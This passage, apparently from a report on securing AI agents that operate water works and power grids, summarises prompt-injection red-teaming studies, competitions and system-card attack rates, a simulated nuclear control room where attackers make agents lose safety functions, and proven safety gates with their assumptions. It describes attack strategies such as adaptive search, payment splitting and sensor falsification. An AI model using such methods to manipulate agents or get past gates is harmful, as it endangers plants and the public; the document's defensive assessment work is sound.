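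The main automated attack on the agent defences was a search. A language model proposed a malicious text, a program tried it on the defended agent and scored the result, and the model used the score to propose a better one, for up to 800 queries per scenario. When the defence was a filter, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score. The table shows the results for four filters protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in simulated office tasks.

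| Filter | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard did best, stopping every fixed attack, but the search still got past it in 71% of scenarios, typically within about 50 queries. PIGuard also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by almost half. In a control room, an equivalent filter would block the agent from doing much of its work.

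The results for another model, GPT-5 Mini, are a stronger warning about fixed tests. No fixed attack succeeded against it, with or without a defence, so a vendor could have truthfully reported a perfect score. But the adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence.

Human attackers did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios covered by both the contest and the search, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. An assessor should therefore not accept an automated test as a substitute for skilled human attackers.

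These percentages may not apply directly to a plant. The filters were mostly small, the tasks came from offices, and an outsider who emails a work order to a utility would not normally see a filter's confidence score. But the participants in the contest often had limited feedback too. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs in which the agent commits to its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the design itself would block the attack in most of their scenarios. Such designs suit fewer tasks, but their security comes from limiting what the attacker's text can influence, which a detection rate doesn't measure.

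### Success rates by number of attempts

Some developers now use their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests, to report how an attacker's success rate grows with repeated attempts. In VentureBeat's comparison of documents published up to May 2026, Anthropic gave results for up to 200 attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection test.

The table shows results for four of Anthropic's Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the two newest models from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the result of applying the formula for independent attempts to the single-attempt rate.

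| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. In some, the safeguard fails within a few attempts, while in the rest extra attempts achieve little. The slower growth is reassuring for the average scenario, but an attacker can choose the one where the safeguard is weakest.

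Results also depend on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer screen, the same number of attempts broke through 57.1% of the time, even with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. A utility whose agent works through operators' screens can't rely on results from a coding test.

Opus 5, from July 2026, shows how fast models are improving. Schneier quotes comparable figures of 16.5% within 15 attempts for the best rival, Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechFeed, the test covers 28 scenarios and uses a collection of 1,130 attacks. It therefore measures resistance to existing attacks, and an adaptive search found attacks that worked on GPT-5 Mini despite its perfect score on fixed ones. Fifteen attempts are also too few to show whether the attack success rate levels off at 3%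 or approaches certainty by the thousandth attempt.

Public competitions allow more attempts and use human attackers. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built from 22 models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). About 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed in every type of scenario. The organisers then replayed some of the best attacks. A single attack broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten together broke nearly all of them for most models.

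*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition against 13 models. The attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew more than most real attackers would, since they saw the agent's earlier conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. But each attempt was a single message, with no chance to build on the agent's reply.

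Three of the findings bear on the formula:

- For each model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. The participants did not run out of attacks that worked.
- The weaknesses were uneven. About 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 broke 13 of 37 scenarios and left the other 24 intact.
- Successful attacks often worked again. When the organisers reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded. At a slip rate of 0.5%, the first success takes about 200 attempts on average, and the next may take two.

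Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But none of the attacks selected from those that had beaten the weakest open model in the replay succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a utility uses can therefore develop attacks on a strong one.

### A simulated nuclear control room

All of these tests used office, shopping or programming tasks. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to plant operation and was built with help from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. A language model plays all five members of a control-room team, including a senior operator with final authority and an adviser who reviews decisions. The attacker sends up to ten messages per session, posing as a manager or vendor, for example, and receives a summary of what each message triggered. The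 attack succeeds if the simulated plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. The simulator determines this from the plant's state, so the result doesn't depend on another language model's judgment.

Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 8.7% of sessions, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 in 11.4%, and Gemma 4 in 12.1%. If sessions were independent, an attacker who ran ten would have a 60% to 72% chance of succeeding at least once, depending on the model. These were smaller models, and stronger ones might do better.

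The replayed messages were fixed in advance, so they couldn't adapt to the model under test. In a separate experiment, the attacking program generated new sessions for each of two models. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of these sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best replay score but did worse here, losing a safety function in 37.5% of sessions, several times its replay rate. Lee and colleagues had filtered the recorded sessions, so adaptation may explain only part of the increase.

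Adding safeguards had mixed effects. A stack of ten guardrails, including checks on a sender's identity and on who may approve an action, lowered GPT-5.4 mini's average loss rate from 27.1% to 20.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. With all the guardrails and the adviser in place and a start from normal operation, GPT-5.4 mini failed in 1.4% of 72 sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43.1%. In the logs, the adviser running on Claude often approved requests that the one running on GPT vetoed. Lee and colleagues ask for repeated runs before anyone relies on the size of the gap between the two failure rates. Even so, a vendor who has tested a safeguard with one model shouldn't claim the same result for another, and a utility that changes its agent's model has to test again.

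The four models rarely failed in the same sessions. Fifty of the 149 sessions beat at least one model, but none beat all four. A panel in which any one model had a veto would therefore have blocked every attack in the set. Lee and colleagues call this an upper bound, and Dziemian's results suggest the panel would not keep blocking every attack. Nobody had designed the recorded sessions to beat four models at once, and attacks that beat a strong model often beat others too.

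### The best case for learned safeguards

Some learned safeguards have held up through long and well-funded attacks. The best documented are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, trained filters that check both what a user asks a chatbot and what it answers to block detailed help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. In the company's first bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

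That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Its successor refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed about 24% more computing. When Anthropic opened it to the public in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels within a week, at least one of them with a method that worked on every question. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and that about 1,700 hours of attacks had uncovered one serious weakness. With 18,000 dosing commands a year, the water works would have about 68 extra false rejections at the 0.38% rate and about 9 false rejections at the 0.05% rate.

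This is much better than the filters in Nasr's study, and it shows that sustained investment can make attacks slow and expensive. Control commands are harder to filter, though, because their danger can depend on the state of the plant, as with the dosing pump and the flow. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whenever someone asks for them, so a filter can recognise them from the text.

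Resistance to prompt injection has improved as well. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. With a sample that size, attacks could still succeed in as many as about one in 43 scenarios. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He accepts that developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. Even if those 6,000 attempts were independent and typical, as many as 1 in 2,000 attacks could succeed, and at that rate an attacker with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

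### How many attempts to assume

The competitions' prize money gives a rough price per attempt. The first competition offered $171,800 and drew 1.8 million attempts, or about 10 cents per attempt. The second offered $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt. Many participants probably came for practice or reputation as well as money, so a criminal might have to pay more. But at these prices, 10,000 attempts would cost between $1,000 and $1,500, which an attacker at security level 2 could afford.

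AI is also reducing the effort needed to attack industrial equipment. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026) warned that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of industrial controllers, including models built for safety functions. The attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet or poorly protected, and disguise their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies write that AI lets the attackers revise their code quickly and greatly reduces the time and expertise they need.

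The agencies judge that the attackers are mainly studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. They don't report how many attempts the attackers made or describe any physical damage, and the activity doesn't involve prompt injection. The attackers are refining their techniques against specific controller models, which matters to an assessor because people who can rehearse against a controller could also rehearse against a commercial filter. An exposed controller also lets them bypass the agent and its filter entirely, which red-teaming the filter would not reveal. Benny Czarny, a security executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, argues for removing the attacker's path to critical systems rather than relying on better AI detection.

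The UK AI Security Institute has measured how far AI models get when they attack simulated networks without human help. In results from March 2026, the newest models completed on average fewer than two of the seven steps needed to disrupt a simulated industrial control system. They got further on a simulated corporate network, and using ten times as much computing on an attack improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This increase required no extra skill from the person running the attack. Developers have since released stronger models, so an assessor should treat these results as a minimum.

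An assessor should decide separately how many attempts the attacker gets in rehearsal and at the plant. For an attacker at level 2, 10,000 rehearsal attempts is a reasonable minimum. At level 3 and above, I would set no limit on rehearsal and would assume that the attacker arrives with an attack that has already beaten a copy of the filter. The attacker gets fewer attempts at the plant, where they are limited by how many outside documents the agent reads and how quickly staff react to an alarm. If the agent reads 40 such documents a day and nobody investigates blocked commands, an attacker who can tamper with one in ten gets about 1,500 attempts a year.

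### What a credible test report contains

A red-team report should start by stating the attackers' goal. For the water works, an attack succeeds if the simulator calculates that water above pH 11 has left the plant. A language model is a poor judge of success because attackers can fool it too. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attacker sometimes learned to earn high scores without achieving anything, so they checked successful attacks by hand.

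The report should then describe what the attackers knew. They should have the filter's documentation, a copy of the filter to practice on and, if an insider could get it, the code. The vendor can't keep the design secret from every former employee and customer, so the attackers should have this access even if the vendor objects that real attackers know less. Additional tests can give attackers less information, for example to show how much harder the attack becomes when they can't see the filter's score.

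The budget should cover attempts, hours, computing and prize money, and the report should describe the testers' skills, because the success rate per attempt depends on who is trying. In Nasr's contest, 9.3% of submissions beat one unprotected model and 23.8% beat the same model behind PromptGuard. Different people attacked the two versions, with different amounts of effort, so the filter probably didn't make the agent easier to beat.

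Testers must be free to change their approach after each failure, and the test report should show that they did. If the vendor repairs a weakness during the test, the testers should attack the repaired version with a full new budget. The testers and the utility should agree on a stopping rule before the test begins, and the report should state it. A vendor who can end the test after a good week, or leave out the week before a repair, can make the safeguard look stronger than it is. People outside the vendor should run the test, and they should earn more for breaking the safeguard than for passing it.

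For each hazard, the results should show the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, with scenarios the testers never broke counted in the total. The median number of attempts to a first success can mislead because it usually excludes the unbroken scenarios. The report should also include the false-rejection rate and the exact versions of the filter and the agent's model.

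For the water works, a useful result might read: "Six outside testers with the filter's code made 20,000 attempts over eight weeks. They sent water above pH 11 out of the simulated works 31 times, first on attempt 212, and always by holding the pump rate constant and then cutting the flow." The vendor could also describe that result as 99.8% detection, but the assessor needs the longer version to see that the filter fails against an attack that takes little effort, and which sequence of commands another safeguard must stop.

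## Judging a formal proof of safety

A gate could have stopped all 31 of those attacks by calculating the dose that each command would produce. If the developer can also prove that the gate never releases a command that would push the water above pH 11, it no longer matters whether the attacker makes 20,000 attempts or 20 million. Such a proof usually shows that a gate outside the agent keeps the process in its safe set whatever the agent proposes, not that the agent itself is safe.

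### Why the number of attempts drops out

Most of these proofs establish three facts about a safe set *S*:

- The process starts in *S*.
- From any state in *S*, every command that the gate releases leads to another state in *S*.
- From any state in *S*, the process also stays in *S* when the gate refuses a command.

If all three hold, then by induction the process is in *S* after one step, therefore after two, and so on without end.

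The proof covers every command the gate might release, including one that a skilled attacker would find only on the millionth attempt. An attacker's chance of getting past a filter approaches certainty as attempts accumulate, but with a proof, harm requires one of its assumptions to be false. If there is a 2% chance that some assumption is false, the chance of harm is at most 2%, however many commands the attacker tries. This limit doesn't hold if the attacker can make an assumption false, for example by finding a way around the gate, because the chance of success then grows with repeated attempts.

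*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses induction to prove that a gate for office agents never lets a system enter a forbidden state. In the proof, a blocked action leaves the state unchanged. That is reasonable for a bank transfer, because the balance stays the same, but a plant's state keeps changing after an action is blocked, as water keeps flowing and a boiler keeps heating.

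### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose an agent controls the pump that fills a water tank. The tank has a floor area of 100 m², and its water level must never exceed 5 m. The pump delivers 120 m³ an hour, and the level sensor is accurate to within 0.05 m. Every five minutes, the agent requests that the pump be on or off, and the gate allows or rejects the request.

The pump delivers 10 m³ in five minutes, which raises the level by 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 m. The gate therefore subtracts 0.1 m for the pumping and 0.05 m for the sensor, and lets the pump run only if the reading is 4.85 m or lower. Otherwise the pump stays off for the next five minutes.

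To prove that the level never exceeds 5 m, assume that it is at or below 5 m at the start of a step. There are two cases:

- If the pump runs, the reading was at most 4.85 m, so the true level was at most 4.85 + 0.05 = 4.90 m. By the end of the step it is at most 4.90 + 0.10 = 5.00 m.
- If the pump is off, no water enters, so the level can't rise above where it was.

In both cases the level is still at or below 5 m when the next step starts, so the same argument applies to every later step. The proof doesn't use the agent's reason for wanting the pump on.

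It does rely on at least ten assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The level starts at or below 5 m | Staff switch on the gate when the tank is already too full | The induction has no starting point |
| The sensor is within 0.05 m and its reading is current | Dirt makes the sensor read 0.2 m low | The level can reach 5.15 m |
| The tank's area is 100 m² at every height | The tank narrows near the top | The same water raises the level further |
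| The pump delivers at most 120 m³ an hour | The utility fits a 180 m³ pump | The level can reach 5.05 m |
| No other water enters | Someone opens a second inlet | The level rises even with the pump off |
| The pump stops when commanded | A relay sticks | The level rises by up to 1.2 m an hour |
| The gate decides every five minutes | Its computer freezes while the pump is running | The pump keeps running |
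| Every pump command passes through the gate | An engineer's laptop can also start the pump | The gate has no effect on those commands |
| The software follows the rule | A programmer confuses centimetres with metres | The proof describes a different program |
| 5 m is the right limit | The overflow pipe is at 4.9 m | The tank spills while obeying the rule |

The calculation leaves no margin, so if the pump delivered 5% more than its rating, the level could exceed the limit by half a centimetre. An engineer would probably lower the threshold to 4.80 m or less and add a timer to the pump's own controller that stops the pump unless the gate renews its permission.

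The gate is conservative, so it may block pumping when the true level is just above 4.80 m, which leaves about 20 m³ of the tank unused. Deciding every minute instead of every five would raise the threshold to 4.93 m, because the pump adds only 0.02 m in a minute.

The proof also does not cover running dry, so a gate that never allowed pumping would pass. Suppose the town draws up to 90 m³ an hour and the level must stay above 1 m. The level can fall by 0.075 m in a step, so the gate has to switch the pump on at any reading below 1.125 m, overriding the agent if necessary. This second proof assumes that the pump will start on command, which requires electricity and a supply of water, whereas the first assumed only that it would stop.

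### Methods for larger systems

The tank has one variable and one pump. For anything larger, engineers need more systematic ways to work out which commands are safe.

Lui Sha described the Simplex design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify fully with a simple one that engineers can verify. A switch monitors the process and hands control to the simple controller before the process reaches a state from which that controller can't recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller uses control laws from the older 747. An AI agent can take the place of the complex controller, and the proof then covers only the switch and the simple controller.

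The switch must act before the process reaches its limit. Suppose a heated vessel must stay below 90 °C, and stored heat raises its temperature by another 6 °C after the burner shuts off. At 87 °C the vessel is still within its limit, but no controller can stop it from passing 90 °C, so the switch must act before 84 °C. The assessor should ask how the developer calculated that margin, and whether anyone regularly tests the backup, which may sit idle for months.

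Du and Chan offer a related template for proving that a control loop stays stable when a language model picks set points for a fast conventional controller. The proof requires that the fast controller tolerate small disturbances and that the probability of a large model error be known. Someone would have to measure that probability, and an attacker could change it. A gate that rejects every set point outside a fixed range limits the error without any measurement of the model.

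Shielding accounts for what can happen beyond the next step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) compute in advance which actions are safe in each state, then either offer the learned controller only those actions or replace its unsafe choices. The computation starts with all the states that satisfy the limits and repeatedly removes any state from which no action is sure to keep the process inside the remaining set. It stops when no more states need to be removed.

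Suppose the tank's pump must run for at least 15 minutes once it starts, to protect the motor. The simple gate would start it at a reading of 4.85 m, and 15 minutes later the level could be 5.20 m. A shield deletes the states in which the pump still has to run and the tank has too little room left. It then allows a start only at 4.65 m or below. The difficulty is the number of states. A grid with 20 switchable lines has more than a million possible layouts, even without counting differences in how much power each customer is using.

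Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that shielding requires knowledge of how the environment behaves, which they say language-model agents inherently lack. This objection is strong for an agent that browses the web or helps in a hospital, but weaker for one that controls a tank or a power line, whose behaviour engineers have long modelled.

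Barrier functions avoid listing the states. The engineer finds a function *B*(*x*) that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the tank, *B* can be the remaining headroom, 5 m minus the level. The gate then requires every step to satisfy

*B*(*x*ₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) *B*(*x*ₜ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

After *t* steps, *B* is at least (1 − γ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. With γ = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be safe, as in the original tank rule. A smaller γ slows the process as it approaches the limit. With γ = 0.2, each step may use at most a fifth of the remaining headroom. At a true level of 4 m the pump can run at full speed, but at 4.9 m the level may rise by only 0.02 m, which limits a variable-speed pump to 24 m³ an hour. The gate can then choose the permitted speed closest to the agent's request instead of refusing it.

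Checking a barrier function is much easier than finding one, especially for a grid with thousands of interacting parts. The function must also leave at least one permitted command in every safe state, or the gate will eventually have no command it can release. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the guarantee weakens when the environment stops behaving as assumed.

Reachability analysis calculates every state the process could reach from a given starting point. If the tank's sensor reads 4.50 m, the true level is between 4.45 and 4.55 m. After an hour without a gate, the level could be as low as 3.55 m if the pump stayed off and the town drew as much as it could, or as high as 5.75 m if the pump ran and nobody used any water. The upper end is above the limit, so the agent needs a gate, which lowers the upper end to 5.00 m.

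This method suits dangerous sequences of commands, such as fixing the dosing pump's rate and then cutting the flow. A gate that tracks the plant's state calculates the resulting dose and refuses the second command, even though cutting the flow is normally harmless.

Exact calculations soon become too large as variables are added. If each variable can take 100 values, three variables give a million combinations and ten give 10²⁰. Engineers therefore enclose the reachable states in a simpler, slightly larger shape. The proof remains valid, but the gate blocks some safe commands.

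### Proofs about the agent itself

Verifying the agent's neural network directly is hard because the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially with the network's size. Many networks consist of units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Each unit therefore has two cases, and a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verification tool that rules out most combinations early, and used it to prove properties of networks of that size for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Newer tools can handle much larger networks, but mainly for narrow questions such as whether a small change to one image can change its label.

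A language model's billions of parameters are one obstacle to a formal proof. Another is that nobody has a precise description of all the work orders a utility might receive, or of what makes the model's answer to each one correct. By contrast, the collision-avoidance networks had five numerical inputs, such as distance and speed, so engineers could define a range for each.

Smaller learned controllers, such as Yokogawa's, are more realistic candidates. But in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann writes that even for these, a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She suggests training a second network to produce a certificate, a mathematical object similar to a barrier function, and checking it with a small trusted program. The search for the certificate need not be reliable, because a bad certificate fails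 the check.

Another approach is to restrict what untrusted text can make the agent do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the facts the program needs from the untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every action. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark of office work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

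Suppose an operator asks such an agent to set a tank's target level to the figure in an inspection report. A sentence hidden in the report can't add a command to the dosing pump, because the agent wrote the whole program before opening the report. The hidden sentence could still change the figure, so the policy has to state which sources may supply a target level. CaMeL is also poorly suited to an agent that carries out work orders, since the untrusted document has to supply the steps. And it offers no protection if the agent misunderstands an honest request.

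Wu and colleagues' design, executable proof-constrained action, checks the action rather than the documents. The agent must enter each action in a fixed form, and ordinary code translates the form into logic. A program called a solver then checks whether the action, the current state and the written safety rules can all be true together. If they contradict one another, the gate blocks the action.

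In one test, agents tried to get around a transfer limit of 500 by splitting a large payment into small ones or changing the limit. Conventional access rules, which checked each step separately, stopped only half of the attacks from four of the five models that took part. A language model used as a judge stopped 43% to 100%, depending on the agent's model. The solver kept a running total and stopped every attack without blocking legitimate payments. Wu and colleagues present these results as illustrations of the mechanism, not a statistical benchmark, and their tests covered only payments and data theft.

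Anyone who adapts this design to a plant has to change what the solver searches for. Suppose the tank's sensor reads 4.90 m, so the true level is between 4.85 and 4.95 m. If the solver searches for a level at which pumping is safe, it finds 4.85 m and releases the command, although the tank overflows if the level is really 4.95 m. The solver has to search for a level at which pumping is *unsafe*, and release the command only if there isn't one. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the system had its exact state, so both searches would lead to the same decision.

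They also acknowledge that their proof shows only that the agent will not violate the written rules. If those rules omit a hazard, the agent can cause it and still pass the solver's check.

### A gate for a power grid

TwinGridShield (Rafy, August 2026) is the closest published example of a proven gate between a language-model agent and grid equipment. Its central proposition assumes that nothing bypasses the gate, that the equipment carries out only commands the gate releases, and that the gate's model exactly predicts every quantity that the safe set limits.

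Rafy ran the 500 simulated attacks on a standard test grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. The gate released none of the 421 unsafe commands, while the text filter released 210. A random selector stood in for the agent and was set to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time, from the eight most harmful options available. Because the gate's own model also labelled the commands as safe or unsafe, the gate's result confirms only that its program follows its rule.

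A less prominent result shows the difference between the two safeguards more clearly. In another 500 trials without an attack, the generator proposed 40 unsafe commands, which represented the agent's own mistakes. The text filter released all 40 because they came with no suspicious text. The gate blocked them for the same reason it blocked the others, and it blocked no safe commands. Its decisions typically took less than a millisecond.

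Rafy then gave the gate inaccurate data about the grid and counted the share of truly unsafe commands that it released:

| Error in the gate's data | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' loads differ from the gate's figures by up to | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Lines can carry less than the gate's figures by | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low, but overstated line ratings all err in the dangerous direction. Once an assumption is false, the number of attempts matters again. If 30.09% of unsafe commands get through, an attacker who proposed them at random would need three or four attempts on average, and one who knew which lines had overstated ratings might need only one.

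The tank's gate allows for sensor error, but Rafy's gate has no margin for errors in its data. If engineers knew that ratings might be overstated by up to 20%, they could have the gate use 80% of each rating. That would have stopped every unsafe command in the ratings experiment, but also refused some safe ones. Rafy recommends such margins for use in the field, along with checks that measurements are recent.

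The proposition is also narrower than the tank's proof. It covers one command at a time and the steady flow of power afterwards, but not voltage, cascading failures or sequences of commands. It also does not cover the next hour, when rising demand may overload a line without any command from the agent. Grid operators normally require the grid to survive the sudden loss of any one line or generator, but Rafy leaves that check to future work. A command that passes the gate could therefore leave the grid in a state where a single fault causes an overload.

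### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Gates of this kind are part of a larger and more contested proposal. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee requires a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. In Rafy's gate, the grid model serves as the world model, the safe set serves as the specification, and a three-line argument on paper takes the place of the verifier.

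Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because testers can miss a weakness that an adversary later finds. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They would accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm instead of absolute proof, but concede that harm is hard to define formally.

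Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but they proved only that it was free of certain internal faults, not that the lander would land. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He adds that the gravest threats from AI are too complex to model. To predict what a new virus would do to a person, a developer might have to simulate trillions of cells, but the most advanced simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a perfect model, nobody could collect the initial data it would need. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar argument about biology.

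A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the proposals were often narrower than he suggests. For example, a machine that makes DNA might come with a proof that it can't produce certain known pathogens, and that proof doesn't require simulating the human body.

Control systems also have the advantage that engineers wrote down many of their limits long before AI agents existed. These include the height of a tank's rim, the rating of a line, and a water company's permitted pH range. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes constraints on meaning, such as whether a text is fair, from structural constraints, such as capacity and the conservation of flow. A gate can enforce structural constraints with arithmetic.

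Dickson's conclusion allows for such a gate, because he accepts that developers may obtain guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. Each prediction by the tank's gate needs to cover only five minutes, and the gate's margins are large enough to allow for the approximation's error. His objection is more persuasive where staying within the written limits does not reliably prevent harm. Water can meet every listed limit and still contain a harmful substance that nobody thought to list, and a blackout can spread through equipment that the gate's model leaves out. He is also right that the model needs accurate data, which an attacker may falsify.

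The largest attempt to settle the question in practice, a £59 million programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and led until recently by Dalrymple, has changed direction. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would provide guarantees like those ARIA said people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. An archived version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed energy networks among the possible uses and stated that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain.

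Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that the programme would no longer focus narrowly on controlling physical systems. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. The programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI and moved the money into general tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, although existing projects will continue.

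ARIA attributes these changes to the unexpectedly fast progress of AI, not to a failed proof, so they are weak evidence that the original goal was impossible. Ammann, who now directs the programme, still hopes it will reach energy and industrial control before it ends in late 2027. The programme has not yet put a gatekeeper in charge of a working grid or waterworks, so an assessor can't cite it as an example.

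### What to ask about a proof

The assessor should first ask the developer to state the proved property in a sentence that a plant operator would understand. An attacker can still do anything that the property doesn't rule out. An attacker who controls the agent at the tank can't make the tank overflow, but can switch the pump on and off six times an hour, more than many large motors can withstand. Rafy notes that his gate can't determine whether an operator's objective is legitimate, so the utility still needs controls on who may request what.

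The developer should state which model of the process the proof uses and how wrong that model can be before the proof fails. This should include a table like the one for the tank, with a margin for each quantity that can vary. A test of the gate should use a different, more detailed model to decide which commands are unsafe. Otherwise the test will repeat the gate's mistakes, as the matched test of TwinGridShield would have done.

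Reviewers should check whether anything can bypass the gate. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, defines each level of autonomy partly by gates that can't be bypassed. It also finds that evidence becomes much less complete as agents move from reading data to making changes. At a plant, testers should work from the agent's server with the agent's passwords and try to reach the equipment by every route that avoids the gate. They should also cut the gate's power and confirm that commands stop.

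The assessor then needs to know who checked the code. A proof on paper covers a formula, which the program running in the plant may not match. Rafy's prototype had seven small software tests, which is reasonable for research but too little for a substation. Developers can do better by proving the code itself. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs have historically taken years for a few thousand lines of code, which is a good reason to keep the gate small. AI may now write much of the proof, which is acceptable if a small, trusted program checks every step. People still have to review the specification and the assumptions, and confirm that the proof applies to the version installed in the plant.

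Finally, the proof should cover what happens after the gate blocks a command. At the tank, the pump switches off, and the proof covers that case. TwinGridShield withholds the command and hands control to a person or another controller, but Rafy didn't test what happens next. If a line is already overloaded, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice, and a gate that allows only fully safe results might block a command that would remove most of the overload. The developer should show that in every state the plant can reach, including emergencies, either the gate has a safe command to release or the backup can act before the equipment fails.

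## Checking the measurements and models a proof relies on

The proof for the water tank assumes that the level sensor is accurate to within 0.05 m. Suppose an attacker makes the sensor report 4.00 m when the level is really 4.95 m. The gate lets the pump run, as its rule requires, and the water passes the 5 m limit two and a half minutes later. The proof is still valid because it only covers a tank with a working sensor. Neither the agent nor an operator approving the command from a screen would notice the error, because both rely on the same sensor reading.

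An assessor therefore has to examine a gate's inputs as closely as its logic. Those inputs include measurements, which an attacker can falsify, and records of the plant's equipment, which staff can get wrong.

### How grid operators check their meters

A power grid has far more sensors than a single tank, and its operator can compare them with one another. Suppose two power lines supply a town, each with its own meter, and a third meter measures the total. If the line meters read 60 and 40 megawatts (MW), the third should read 100 MW, and any other reading shows that something is wrong.

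State estimation extends this comparison to a whole grid. In its simplified linear form,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

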